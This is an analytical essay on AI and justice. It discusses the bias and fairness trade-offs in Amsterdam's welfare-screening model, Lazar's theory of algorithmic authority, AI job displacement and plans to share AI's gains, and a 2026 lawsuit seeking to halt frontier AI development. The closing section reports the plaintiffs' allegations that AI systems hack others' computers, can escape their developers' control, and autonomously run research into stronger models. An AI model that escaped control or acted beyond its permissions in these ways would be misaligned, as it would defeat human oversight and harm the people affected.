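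Researchers proved the general result in a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica reported that it wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The program's makers replied that a given score meant about the same for both groups. Both were largely right. Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the two kinds of equality are linked by a formula, in which *p* is the share of a group that really is ineligible (or, for COMPAS, that reoffends):

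share of innocent people flagged = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (wrong flags/right flags) × share of guilty people caught

For group A this gives 0.25 × 1 × 0.5, or 12.5%, and for group B 0.111 × 1 × 0.5, or 5.6%. If *p* differs between groups, an imperfect model cannot equalise all three of the other quantities. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores. Unless prediction is perfect or the groups have the same *p*, three conditions cannot all hold: a score means the same thing in both groups, innocent people have the same average score in both groups, and guilty people have the same average score in both groups.

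A more accurate model can reduce several biases at once. The proofs show only that it can't eliminate all of them. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the trade-off when it compares it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing one bias always increases another.

They also treat *p* as known, but in Amsterdam it was uncertain. The figures in the table imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others counted as worth investigating. If investigators were harsher with foreigners, they caused some of that difference themselves, and no measure based on their verdicts could have revealed it.

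The city chose to equalise the share of all people in each group whom it wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This was reasonable, but it could hide unequal risks among eligible people. If the model in the example wrongly flagged 100 people in each group, the city would have called it fair, although eligible people in group A would still face a higher risk of being wrongly flagged (12.5% against 11.1%).

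### The pilot

To correct the bias, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. Among the remaining cases, they did the reverse. The gap between nationalities almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and men fared no better. De Zwart had similarly warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still unfair to migrant women.

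In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding the applications that deserved attention. The bias had also changed direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than foreign ones. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low for ordinary applicants, which would have been easy to fix, but it has no such explanation for the change in bias.

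The city could not tell from the pilot whether the model was more biased than the caseworkers. The magazine's article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the old screening, so the city had nothing to compare it with.

De Koning's team wanted another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that revealed an enormous bias. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to using caseworkers, who were also biased according to its own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision".

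### Lazar's account of governing power

Equal error rates would not have satisfied de Zwart or the Participation Council, who objected to the city using such a model at all. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) explains what else an objector might reasonably demand. It defines power over people as the ability to affect their interests, options or beliefs when they cannot do the same in return, and gives allocating welfare as an example. This power is greater if it affects people more deeply, covers more of their lives or reaches more of them. A prejudiced caseworker harms the people whose files they handle, but a fault in a model can affect every applicant in the city.

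To govern, for Lazar, is to settle, implement and if necessary enforce the norms of an institution or community. Lazar's three questions about power (what people use it for, how they use it and who they are to hold it) give three standards that people who govern must meet:

- **Justified ends.** They use the power for good purposes, with fair results.
- **Legitimate procedures.** They act within limits, apply public rules consistently, and answer to people who can contest their decisions and remove them.
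- **Proper authority.** They have a right to the power, which in Lazar's view must come from the community they govern, through democratic procedures.

Good results are not enough, because a wise ruler whom nobody can restrain could still abuse people and still stands above them. Only limits and authorisation can remove these objections.

Lazar argues that governing by algorithm is hard to square with what philosophers have said about each of these standards. Most theories of authority are about when a state may coerce people and whether they must obey its laws. Lazar imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual city whose software makes every forbidden act impossible, so its rulers don't need to coerce residents, who cannot disobey. We can still sensibly ask what gives the designers the right to decide what everyone else can do. Authority must therefore be a right to govern, and coercion is only one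 way of governing.

Procedure suffers because software does not automatically have what Lazar calls law's accidental virtues. A law has to be public, since people cannot follow a rule they have never heard of, and they can break it openly in protest. Law does not work without these features, so nobody had to add them. Software that blocks an action works equally well in secret, so its designers have to provide openness and room for resistance deliberately, and they may not want to.

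Under the ideal of neutrality, a government should justify its rules without taking sides between its citizens' reasonable views of how to live. A legislature can attempt this by banning only the worst conduct. The designers of a social media platform, by contrast, have to put posts in some order, and users can do only what the designers have made possible. Lazar accepts that the difference is one of degree, since laws and buildings also shape what people can do.

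This argument is about software that connects people to one another, and Lazar expressly excludes models that merely advise officials, so it applies only partly to Amsterdam. Smart Check did not make anything impossible, and old ideas of authority apply easily to a city government. The point about procedure still applies, because a score can redirect thousands of applications without anyone announcing a rule. The point about neutrality also applies in a way. Caseworkers never had to define fairness, but the model's developers had to choose a measure of it, and each measure favoured someone.

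### The three standards in Amsterdam

The city's goals were defensible. It wanted to pay the right people, keep others from running up debts and investigate fewer applicants. De Zwart asked why the city did not instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. That is a fair criticism of its priorities, though a city could do both. A simpler reason to stop was that the model did not achieve the city's goals in the pilot.

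Amsterdam did better on procedure than most governments. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues that those who govern must be able to explain their decisions well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to tell whether they were made legitimately and with authority. This is because citizens cannot enforce limits they cannot check, and their permission means little if they do not know what they are permitting. In Lazar's example, a town secretly chooses a hundred litter constables by lot and keeps no record. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish, nobody can tell a real constable from an impostor. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority. One could say instead that they have authority but cannot prove it, though this would make little difference to the passer-by.

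Explanations can also reveal that officials are applying a rule they have no right to apply. Australia's Robodebt system averaged people's income over time instead of checking what they earned in each period, then sent thousands of them demands to repay benefits. The government had no lawful basis for averaging income this way.

Lazar thinks officials owe explanations mainly to the political community, whereas the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends an individual right to explanation. The Amsterdam case partly supports Lazar. A woman whom the model wrongly flagged could have learned that her assets and addresses had raised her score. She could not have learned from her own file that the model wrongly flagged women more often than men, because that showed only in the totals. Complaints would not have exposed the caseworkers' bias either. In a draft letter from about 2024, the city government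 (Gemeente Amsterdam) counted 301 complaints in three years about how welfare staff treated people. Only four complaints since 2020 had the word "discrimination" in their description. Still, the woman would have needed an explanation of her own score to contest it, so the duty to explain to the community and the duty to explain to the individual complement each other.

The city published an account of the model and later let journalists test it, but it was not fully open. Its Algorithm Register entry, last edited in September 2025, still listed judging applications better than staff as an advantage of the model, although the pilot had shown otherwise two years earlier. The city also could not explain why the bias had reversed. Lazar wants officials to show that a decision is robust, meaning that small changes in the data would not have altered it. Amsterdam could not show this even for the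 overall pattern of its decisions.

Some philosophers reply that accuracy matters more than explanation, since most patients would take a drug that works over one that their doctor can explain. Lazar answers that researchers can test a drug in trials, and that patients have good reason to trust doctors who want them to recover. His point about testing is weak here, because Amsterdam could have tested its model quite well by investigating a random sample of applicants. His point about trust is stronger, because investigators and applicants often have different aims. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports a study in which even a right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in AI.

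Authority was the city's weakest point. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the elected city council, learned of the project the month the pilot was due to begin, after the city had worked on it for years. She felt that the city council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. The welfare recipients' own council had opposed the project, and its request to stop was part of the "valuable input" on the algorithm that Open Research Amsterdam, a city website, credits to it.

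Elected politicians should decide openly which groups bear which errors, and this change included such a decision. An official could reply that Groot Wassink answered to the elected council, which does not vote each time caseworkers get a new checklist, but the council could easily have voted on this change.

The case for also giving applicants a veto is less clear. Lazar locates authority in the community subject to the power, which in Amsterdam could mean all residents or only those who apply for welfare. Residents pay for welfare and elect the council, but few will ever face an investigator. A veto for applicants would protect them but leave everyone else with less say over public money. It would have been more reasonable to require the city to answer applicants' objections in public before the elected council voted.

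An advisory body is in any case a weak safeguard. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) records the abolition of the Participation Council. The city's executive had proposed this in December 2023, the month after Groot Wassink stopped the pilot, though nothing links the two decisions. On a newer advisory council, clients or their representatives must hold at least six of up to twelve seats, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025).

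### What a theory of fair distribution leaves out

If the pilot had succeeded, with fewer investigations and equal error rates on the measure the city had chosen, someone who cared only about fair distribution would have had little to object to. Lazar could still object that officials had chosen the measure without a vote, and that the next official could change it just as quietly. This objection matters because it was mathematically impossible for any model to satisfy every reasonable idea of fairness. Someone had to choose between them, and the people who lost by the choice were entitled to ask who had made it and how they could challenge it. A republican would add that if officials can reverse the choice whenever they like, applicants depend on their goodwill.

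However, a choice made with proper authority can still be unacceptable. Voters, most of them Dutch, might pick the measure that most favored Dutch applicants. Explaining why that would be wrong requires a view about fair shares.

The same is true of the choice between the model and the caseworkers, either of which the council could have authorised. A process that wrongly investigates 30 women and 20 men is less equal than one that wrongly investigates 50 of each, but it is better for both groups. Amsterdam's model had no such advantage, since it led to more investigations, but a future model might, and a council that looked only at the gap between groups would reject it. Rawls's difference principle, which favours the worst-off, is little help when nearly all the applicants are poor. The council would have to decide how much inequality to accept for the sake of fewer mistakes, and Lazar's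 standards of procedure and authority settle only how it should make that decision.

### Where nobody is governing anyone

It was clear who governed whom in Amsterdam, but it is much less clear when a delivery robot's brakes fail and it hits a cyclist. The company that sent it out had made no rules for her and settled none of her disputes. Lazar counts the risks that people impose on others as part of their power over them, so the company's decision to put robots on the street may still need justifying. But asking who authorised that decision does not show how safe the brakes should have been. An elected council could run the same robots after an open debate, and the cyclist would be just as badly hurt. Deciding how safe the brakes should be requires an account of how much risk is acceptable. That account belongs under the standard's requirement that ends be justified, but the standard does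 not provide one.

A shift in the market is even less like government. Lazar mentions artists who now compete with image generators that cost a tiny fraction as much. A publisher can buy a cheap generated picture without an illustrator's permission, and so can thousands of other customers. Together they may end the illustrator's career, although none of them has power over the illustrator in Lazar's sense, in which only agents hold power. Some theorists, such as Sally Haslanger, say that social structures like markets have power too. Even if they are right, nobody holds that power, so there is nobody whose authority the illustrator could question.

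The illustrator can question the companies that trained their models on artists' work without asking, and the legislators who wrote the copyright laws. Lazar therefore considers a model trained only on public domain images, and asks whether artists would still have a justified complaint about its spread. If so, they would be claiming a share of the gains from a change that took away their living but benefited almost everyone else, rather than disputing anyone's right to govern.

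## Compensation for lost work and shares in AI's gains

Politicians who see AI as a threat to work talk mostly about lost jobs and incomes, but hardly any propose compensating the people who lose out. Chueri and Törnberg (2026) report this in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, a September study of 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026.

The two political scientists first searched the speeches for words about AI and automation in each parliament's language, which narrowed the set to 19,411 speeches. A language model then picked out the 5,317 that connected AI with work, and recorded whether each speaker described a threat or an opportunity and what the speaker wanted done. The researchers did not give the model the speakers' parties. A human coder read 538 speeches and agreed with the model in 97.8% of cases about whether they were relevant, and nearly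 as closely about what they contained.

The speakers' proposals fell into four groups:

| Response | Share of mentions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | infrastructure, support for firms that adopt AI |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | limits on surveillance, a say for workers, robot taxes |
| Training | 20.6% | reskilling, lessons in using AI |
| Compensation | 2.3% | unemployment insurance, basic income, shorter working hours |

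Parties disagreed about whether there was a problem. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view described a threat to work. More than 80% of such speeches by conservatives, liberals and the radical right mentioned an opportunity, while social democrats described threats and opportunities about equally often. The radical right mentioned opportunity this often even though workers whose jobs are at risk from automation are more likely than others to vote for it.

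Political economists have usually expected technology to create losers first and politicians to argue about compensating them afterwards. Chueri and Törnberg argue that politicians can also influence who loses by deciding earlier which technology to subsidise and what employers may do with it. Most of the speakers in their study were arguing about these earlier decisions. The study covers speeches rather than laws, and its categories overlap, since a robot tax could both slow automation and pay for benefits. But speakers raised compensation so rarely that sorting the speeches differently would hardly change the result. They may have seldom discussed it because few voters have yet lost a job to AI.

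### Evidence of displacement

Unemployment can stay low even when employers are hiring very little. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that US unemployment fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs in that last month. One economist quoted in the article points out that an ageing workforce and lower immigration reduce the number of new jobs the country needs.

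The Budget Lab at Yale University examined whether people were leaving the occupations that AI could most easily automate. It found broad stability in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*.

The best evidence of harm concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used records from the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a gap of 15% a year earlier. Older workers showed no such gap, and the decline came mainly from employers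 hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of it appeared before many people used generative AI, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them.

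Other researchers disagree about the cause. Stanford University's economic policy institute, SIEPR, says several teams have found similar declines in hiring in the United States and Britain. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites an American study that linked slower junior hiring to firms that had adopted AI, but also a Danish one that found no early-career decline specific to adopters. If AI were the cause, adopters should have cut back most.

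The studies that found no effect on employment are weaker evidence against job losses than they seem. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) ask how many jobs AI could have destroyed undetected. By mid-2026, American workers were using generative AI for about 6% of their working hours and saving about 2%, or roughly 0.36 hours for each hour of use. If employers had cut paid work by an hour for every hour saved, employment would have fallen by about 0.36 units for each unit of AI time. When Meng and Chen re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison, the data were consistent with a fall of up to 0.39. The calculation assumes, among other things, that all occupations respond to AI in the same way. Under those assumptions, the data cannot rule out that employers turned all the saved time into job losses, because people have used AI too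 little for even losses of that size to be detectable.

There is no mass displacement, but AI may be seriously harming one group. Many people in that group never got the jobs they might have had without AI, so a scheme that replaces lost salaries would pay them nothing. This is one reason to consider giving everyone a share of AI's gains instead.

The effect could also become much larger. Korinek (2024) explains why with a simple model in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*. In an industrial economy, output depends on capital *K* and labour *L*, and wages rise because labour is scarce. If machines *M* could do everything people do, output would depend on *K* and the sum *L* + *M*. Employers could then replace any worker with a machine, so they would pay a person no more than the machine would cost. If software could do a clerk's job for $10,000 a year, the clerk could not earn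 $40,000 doing it. Korinek assumes that machines, including robots, can replace people perfectly, which is not yet true. Where it became true, owners of machines would receive most of the income that now goes to wages.

### Two plans for sharing the gains

An early plan for this was the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford University proposed in 2020. An AI company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits, for the benefit of humanity, if they ever became enormous. The authors wanted companies to sign early because a promise costs little while such profits are unlikely. Their illustrative schedule works like income tax, with a rate for each band of profit, measured against the output of the whole world:

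- nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output
- 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%
- 20% on profits between 1% and 10%
- 50% on anything above that

Suppose world output is $100 trillion and a company makes $2 trillion in profit. It pays nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion and $200 billion on the remaining $1 trillion. The total is $209 billion, or just over 10% of its profit. A company that made $150 billion in profit would pay $500 million.

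The clause would therefore do little for people who lose their work to AI before a company becomes that rich. A company could also postpone payment for years by spending its income on growth instead of reporting a profit. A company that earned 2% of the world's output might also be powerful enough to break its promise.

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wants the government to take a share of AI companies now. His office announced the plan in June 2026 in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. According to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, every company with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue would give half of its equity to a public fund. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them first, so that the public got a stake only in AI. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year.

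Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, so the first payout would be $350 billion. Divided among about 340 million Americans, that is roughly $1,030 each, close to the $1,000 that Alaska's oil fund paid residents in 2025. But payments of that size would leave nothing for the health care, education and housing that the bill also promises. The office also says that if AI companies lost value, they would bear the losses rather than the government. This is true only in that the government would not have paid for its shares, and the dividend would still halve if the share price did.

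Besides paying dividends, the fund would have a seven-member commission that would vote its shares and could block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate the commissioners from a list supplied by Congress. In Chueri and Törnberg's terms, the dividend compensates people for technological change and the votes help to direct it. The two could conflict, because the commissioners must protect workers as well as keep the fund solvent, and the quickest way to raise the dividend might be to let the companies replace more workers.

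Companies would fight the bill. Congress's research service warned that shareholders could challenge the forced transfer as unconstitutional, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). Yet the general idea of a public stake in AI has unusually wide support. According to the bill's summary, OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed public funds with stakes in AI. President Trump said that making the public a partner in AI companies "would be a beautiful thing", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5% of its shares, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*.

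Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a government stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. A government that owned 5% of OpenAI would share in its profits but could not outvote its other owners, and would lose money if it regulated the company strictly.

### Rawls and the size of the gap

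How much of AI's gains the public should receive is a question of distributive justice, the part of political theory that says who should get which benefits and burdens. Rawls's answer has been the most influential. It consists of two principles, the second in two parts, which makes three requirements in order of priority:

1. Everyone has the same basic liberties, including freedom of speech and conscience, the vote, and the protection of their person.
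2. Jobs and offices are open to all under fair equality of opportunity. People with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever family they come from.
3. Remaining economic inequalities benefit the worst-off as much as possible. This is the difference principle.

The order means that a government may not restrict free speech to make the poor richer, or reserve good jobs for a few families to raise output.

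Suppose a country can automate slowly, faster, or without restriction. Under slow automation, the worst-off would receive $30,000 a year and the best-off $70,000. Faster automation would raise these incomes to $32,000 and $90,000, and unrestricted automation would raise them to $35,000 and $200,000. A strict egalitarian might prefer slow automation. Under Rawls's difference principle, the country should choose unrestricted automation because the worst-off receive the most, even though they gain only $5,000 over slow automation while the best-off gain $130,000. Rawls thought it would be irrational for the worst-off to give up income just so that others had less.

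The first principle may rule that choice out. Rawls requires the political liberties to have "fair value", meaning that citizens with similar ability and motivation should have about the same chance of influencing politics, whether they are rich or poor. People on 200 can pay for campaigns, newspapers and lobbyists that people on 35 cannot. If the country can keep money out of politics, by funding parties publicly and limiting donations, it may still choose 35 and 200. If it can't, it should settle for 32 and 90, even though the worst-off lose 3, or even for 30 and 70 if the owners could still buy too much influence. Rawls offers no formula for how much inequality is too much, so two Rawlsians who agreed on every principle could disagree about automation because they disagreed about how well campaign finance law would work.

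The gap in the AI industry is much larger than the one in this example. The bill's summary calls Elon Musk the world's first trillionaire, and owners that rich could probably get around most limits on donations. This gives a Rawlsian a reason to care who owns the companies as well as who receives the dividends. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), Rawls rejects a welfare state that lets a few people own nearly everything and then tops up everyone else's income. He prefers a "property-owning democracy", which spreads capital and skills widely from the start. Sanders's fund would only partly achieve this. Americans would own half of the industry together, but none of them could sell a share or cast a vote, and seven commissioners would hold a power that now belongs to many shareholders.

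The difference principle also fits badly with compensation, because it gives priority to those who have least rather than those who have lost something. A radiographer whose pay falls from 90 to 50 has lost a great deal but still earns more than a cleaner on 35, so a Rawlsian would help the cleaner first. The radiographer could reply that people plan their lives around expectations that the law encouraged. Rawls accepts that such expectations create claims, but only within a system that is already just. A government would still need some other principle to divide the fund between retraining radiographers and helping cleaners.

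Rawls's theory as a whole covers far more than pay. A Rawlsian can condemn secret mass surveillance as a threat to basic liberties, even if it makes no one poorer. But that objection comes from Rawls's first principle and can't be derived from the difference principle.

### Nozick and the history of a fortune

Robert Nozick, Rawls's colleague at Harvard, thought it was a mistake to compare 30 and 70 with 35 and 200 at all. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argues that the justice of a distribution depends only on how it came about, not on how unequal it is. People are entitled to what they acquired without wronging anyone, and to what others freely gave or sold them. If someone broke these rules in the past, the victims have a claim to redress.

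Robert Nozick's famous example begins with whatever distribution of wealth seems fair. A million fans then each pay the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain 25 cents to watch him play. He ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else, but every fan chose to pay and nobody else lost anything they owned. To restore the original distribution, the state would have to take the money back or forbid the fans to spend it this way. An AI company could make the same argument about the money its subscribers choose to pay.

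On Nozick's view, a displaced clerk has no claim against anyone, because an employer who stops buying a clerk's labour does no more wrong than a customer who changes barbers. Nozick would regard Sanders's bill as theft, since it would take half of what the shareholders own without their consent. He would let a court enforce the Windfall Clause, because the company agreed to it.

Sanders has a serious answer to Nozick. The bill's summary says that companies built their models from "billions of books, videos, songs, photographs" and other people's work. If the companies had no right to take it, their fortunes began with an injustice, and Nozick's theory requires them to compensate the people they wronged. A novelist whose books went into a model would have a larger claim than someone who had never published anything, and a person who had freely licensed their photographs would have none. This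 argument supports a settlement with authors and artists much better than it supports an equal payment to every American.

Nozick suggested one possible basis for broader payments. Where nobody can trace the victims of past injustices, a rough remedy might be to organise society so that its worst-off group does as well as possible, which in practice is very close to Rawls's difference principle. This might apply to training data, since nobody could work out what each of a billion web pages contributed to a model. But the payments would compensate for a particular wrong and stop once the companies had made up for it. A company that trained only on data it had bought would owe nothing, however many people it put out of work, whereas a Rawlsian would tax it the same as a company that had taken its data without paying.

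Many critics think Nozick takes too much for granted about property. Legislatures created limited liability, copyright and patents, and an AI company would be worth much less without them. If so, shareholders cannot claim a right to their shares independent of those laws, and legislators have to choose the laws by some other standard. Unlike Rawls's theory, Nozick's still explains why an illustrator who loses work to AI might feel robbed if the company copied a lifetime's drawings, but only unlucky if it did not.

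### A salary replaced by a dividend

Rawls's difference principle and Nozick's theory are both concerned with who ends up with what. Suppose an insurance claims clerk loses a job that paid $40,000 a year and then receives a public dividend of $40,000 a year. That dividend is much more than any government is offering. Paying it to every American would cost $13.6 trillion a year, almost 40 times the first payout from Sanders's fund. The example is a good test because the clerk's income has not changed, so any remaining complaint must be about something other than income.

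Part of the complaint could still be about money. If everyone receives the dividend, a neighbour who earned the same as the clerk and kept their job now has $80,000. The clerk's income hasn't fallen, but it is now half the neighbour's, and rents may have risen to match what the neighbour can pay.

The clerk has also lost bargaining power. Employees can threaten to leave, and if all the claims clerks in a company stop work together, nobody's claim gets paid. People who live on a dividend have no work to withhold, so if a later Congress cut the payment to $20,000, they could only vote and protest. Defenders of a basic income, such as the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, argue that it gives workers more bargaining power, because people who can live without a wage can refuse bad jobs, so employers have to treat them better. This is true of the neighbour, who still has a job to refuse, but it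 does not help the clerk if nobody wants to hire clerks.

Some writers fear that states will neglect citizens whose labour they do not need. Pensioners are evidence against this, at least in democracies. They do little paid work, but parties compete for their votes and seldom dare to cut their pensions. However, voters believe that pensioners earned this money by working, and younger voters expect to draw a pension themselves. Clerks displaced by AI would lack this advantage. A universal dividend might win similar protection because everybody would receive it, but a benefit for displaced clerks alone would be much easier to cut.

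Relational egalitarians hold that equality is about how people relate to one another rather than how much each has, so they would ask how other people will now treat the clerk. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Elizabeth Anderson objects to theories that compensate people for bad luck, and imagines the letters a state would have to send them. In one, the state regrets that the recipient is too untalented to be worth much to anyone and encloses a cheque. A letter telling the clerk that software now does the job better would be almost as insulting, even if it came with $40,000.

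The terms of payment therefore matter as much as the amount. Welfare applicants in Amsterdam risked an intrusive investigation. A dividend paid to everyone as co-owners requires no investigation and implies nothing about the recipient's worth. Anderson's later book *Private Government* (2017) describes the American workplace as a dictatorship in which bosses can give orders about almost anything, from bathroom breaks to political activity. This suggests that the clerk has gained something by no longer having a boss, but the clerk has no more say than before in what the insurance company or the maker of its software does.

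Self-respect is harder to replace. Rawls counted its social basis among the most important goods a society distributes, and thought that people without a chance of meaningful work would come to feel merely caught in their society rather than members of it. His theory also assumes that citizens cooperate with one another and contribute to society throughout their lives. The difference principle covers more than income, so a Rawlsian could deny that the clerk is as well off as before.

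In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and two colleagues studied unemployment in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had all day to read, and the library had stopped charging for loans, yet they borrowed only about half as many books as before. Men walked slowly and could barely say how they had spent the morning. The villagers were also very poor, so the study cannot show how they would have lived if they had still received a full salary.

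A study by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) comes closer to separating the two. They found that long-term unemployed Germans became noticeably more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement. Their days and incomes changed little, but nobody expected them to have a job any more. This suggests that much of the loss of self-respect comes from failing to meet a social expectation, and that a society could reduce the loss by changing that expectation.

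Writers who look forward to a post-work society build on this possibility. Kathi Weeks argues in *The Problem with Work* (2011) that people have learned to treat paid employment as a moral duty, and that they should demand a basic income and shorter hours instead. John Danaher argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that most jobs are bad for the people who do them and are getting worse. On their view, the clerk has lost a routine of forms and complaints and can now spend that time on children, music or local politics. Most people who say they would miss work probably mean their colleagues, a reason to get up or a sense of being useful, all of which they could find elsewhere.

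This reply is good on self-respect, at least in the long run, and fair on standing. It is much weaker on power, because a retired clerk who has taken up the cello and is admired by the neighbours still depends on a payment that somebody else controls.

Marxists concentrate on that dependence. In Marx's account, workers have to sell their labour because they do not own the means of production. The clerk did not own the insurance company and does not own the software either, but is now worse off in one way. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright distinguished exploitation, in which the rich need the people whose work they live off, from exclusion, in which they would lose nothing if those people disappeared. The clerk has moved from exploitation to exclusion and so can no longer strike.

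Marxists disagree about whether losing the work itself is a harm. The young Marx thought that people realise themselves through labour and that capitalism spoils it. In the third volume of *Capital*, he places true freedom beyond necessary work and calls a shorter working day its basic condition. Both views lead to a demand for common ownership of the machines. Sanders's fund would formally meet half of that demand. Whether it did so in practice would depend on whether the clerk could influence the seven commissioners, and a seat for one representative of labour would help a little.

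Shorter hours at the same pay would protect the clerk's income and some of the clerk's bargaining power. Suppose that five clerks each work five days a week, and software removes a fifth of the work. The company could dismiss one of them, or it could have all five work four days for the same pay. They would share the gain as free time, and each could still withhold labour. But a company that pays five salaries for four clerks' work may lose customers to one that doesn't, and dividing the hours won't help once the software can do everything. While people still do most of the work, though, shorter hours prevent much of the harm that a dividend cannot repair. In Chueri and Törnberg's study, shorter hours made up 36% of the few mentions of compensation.

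### Countries without AI companies

Sanders bases his case for the fund on "the collective knowledge of humanity", but the fund would pay only Americans. About 1.8 million people in the Philippines work in call centres and other outsourced services, mostly for foreign customers. If an American company sells software that answers the phone instead, the customers save money, the company's shareholders make a profit and the American public might receive a dividend. Filipino workers lose their wages, and their government loses the tax revenue. Foreigners would also help pay for the fund, since the bill would take half of the shares held by overseas investors, including pension funds, and give them nothing in return.

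If the argument from humanity's knowledge is right, it is hard to see why only one country's residents should receive the dividend. Divided among everyone in the world, the first $350 billion would come to about $43 a person. The $209 billion from the Windfall Clause would come to about $26 a person, or about $260 if it went only to the poorest 800 million people. These sums are small by the standards of a rich country but could matter a great deal to someone living on $3 a day.

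Rawls did not extend the difference principle to the world. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argues that rich countries must help poor ones until they can run decent institutions of their own, but need not share their wealth beyond that point. He imagines two countries that start out equally rich. One industrialises and the other prefers a more leisurely life, and he sees no reason to tax the first for the benefit of the second. The Philippines already has working institutions, so by this standard it may be owed nothing for lost call-centre work. But unlike the second country in Rawls's example, the Philippines built an industry to serve American customers, and American companies are now automating it.

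Charles Beitz argued in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979) that trade ties countries so closely that the difference principle should apply to all of them. Thomas Nagel (2005) replied that people owe one another this kind of equality only if they live under the same state, which forces laws on them in their own name. No American law forces the caller in Manila to do anything. Still, American officials can decide who may buy advanced chips and on what terms foreign workers may compete, so Nagel's distinction is less clear for AI than for most industries. A supporter of Nozick would ignore the border and say that if companies wrongly took people's writing to train their models, a Filipino journalist has the same claim as an American one.

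A country that loses work to foreign software could tax that software, but it may not be strong enough to resist foreign pressure to drop the tax. Canada planned to tax the revenue that large technology companies earned from Canadian users, but dropped the plan in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. The Philippines has a much smaller economy and depends on American customers for the jobs it wants to protect. It might do better by agreeing on a common tax with other countries in the same position, since an AI company could give up one small market more easily than thirty.

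## The lawsuit to halt frontier AI and the ethics of imposing risk

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from building anything more capable than the models they already have. The nonprofits want to stop these companies from making an AI catastrophe more likely. Such a catastrophe would harm even a call-centre worker in Manila who gets no share of AI's gains.

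### The case against the five companies

Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. Two concern development: letting AI systems improve themselves and building AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, a legal category for harms to the public, such as a factory's pollution of a town's air.

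According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the plaintiffs want two orders. One would bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its own best system on the day the plaintiffs sued. The other would bar the companies from letting AI systems autonomously run research into more capable ones. The first order would set a different ceiling for each company, and the judge would need some way to measure capability. It would also leave existing models running, although all the incidents the plaintiffs cite, such as a false report to the Philadelphia police, involved such models.

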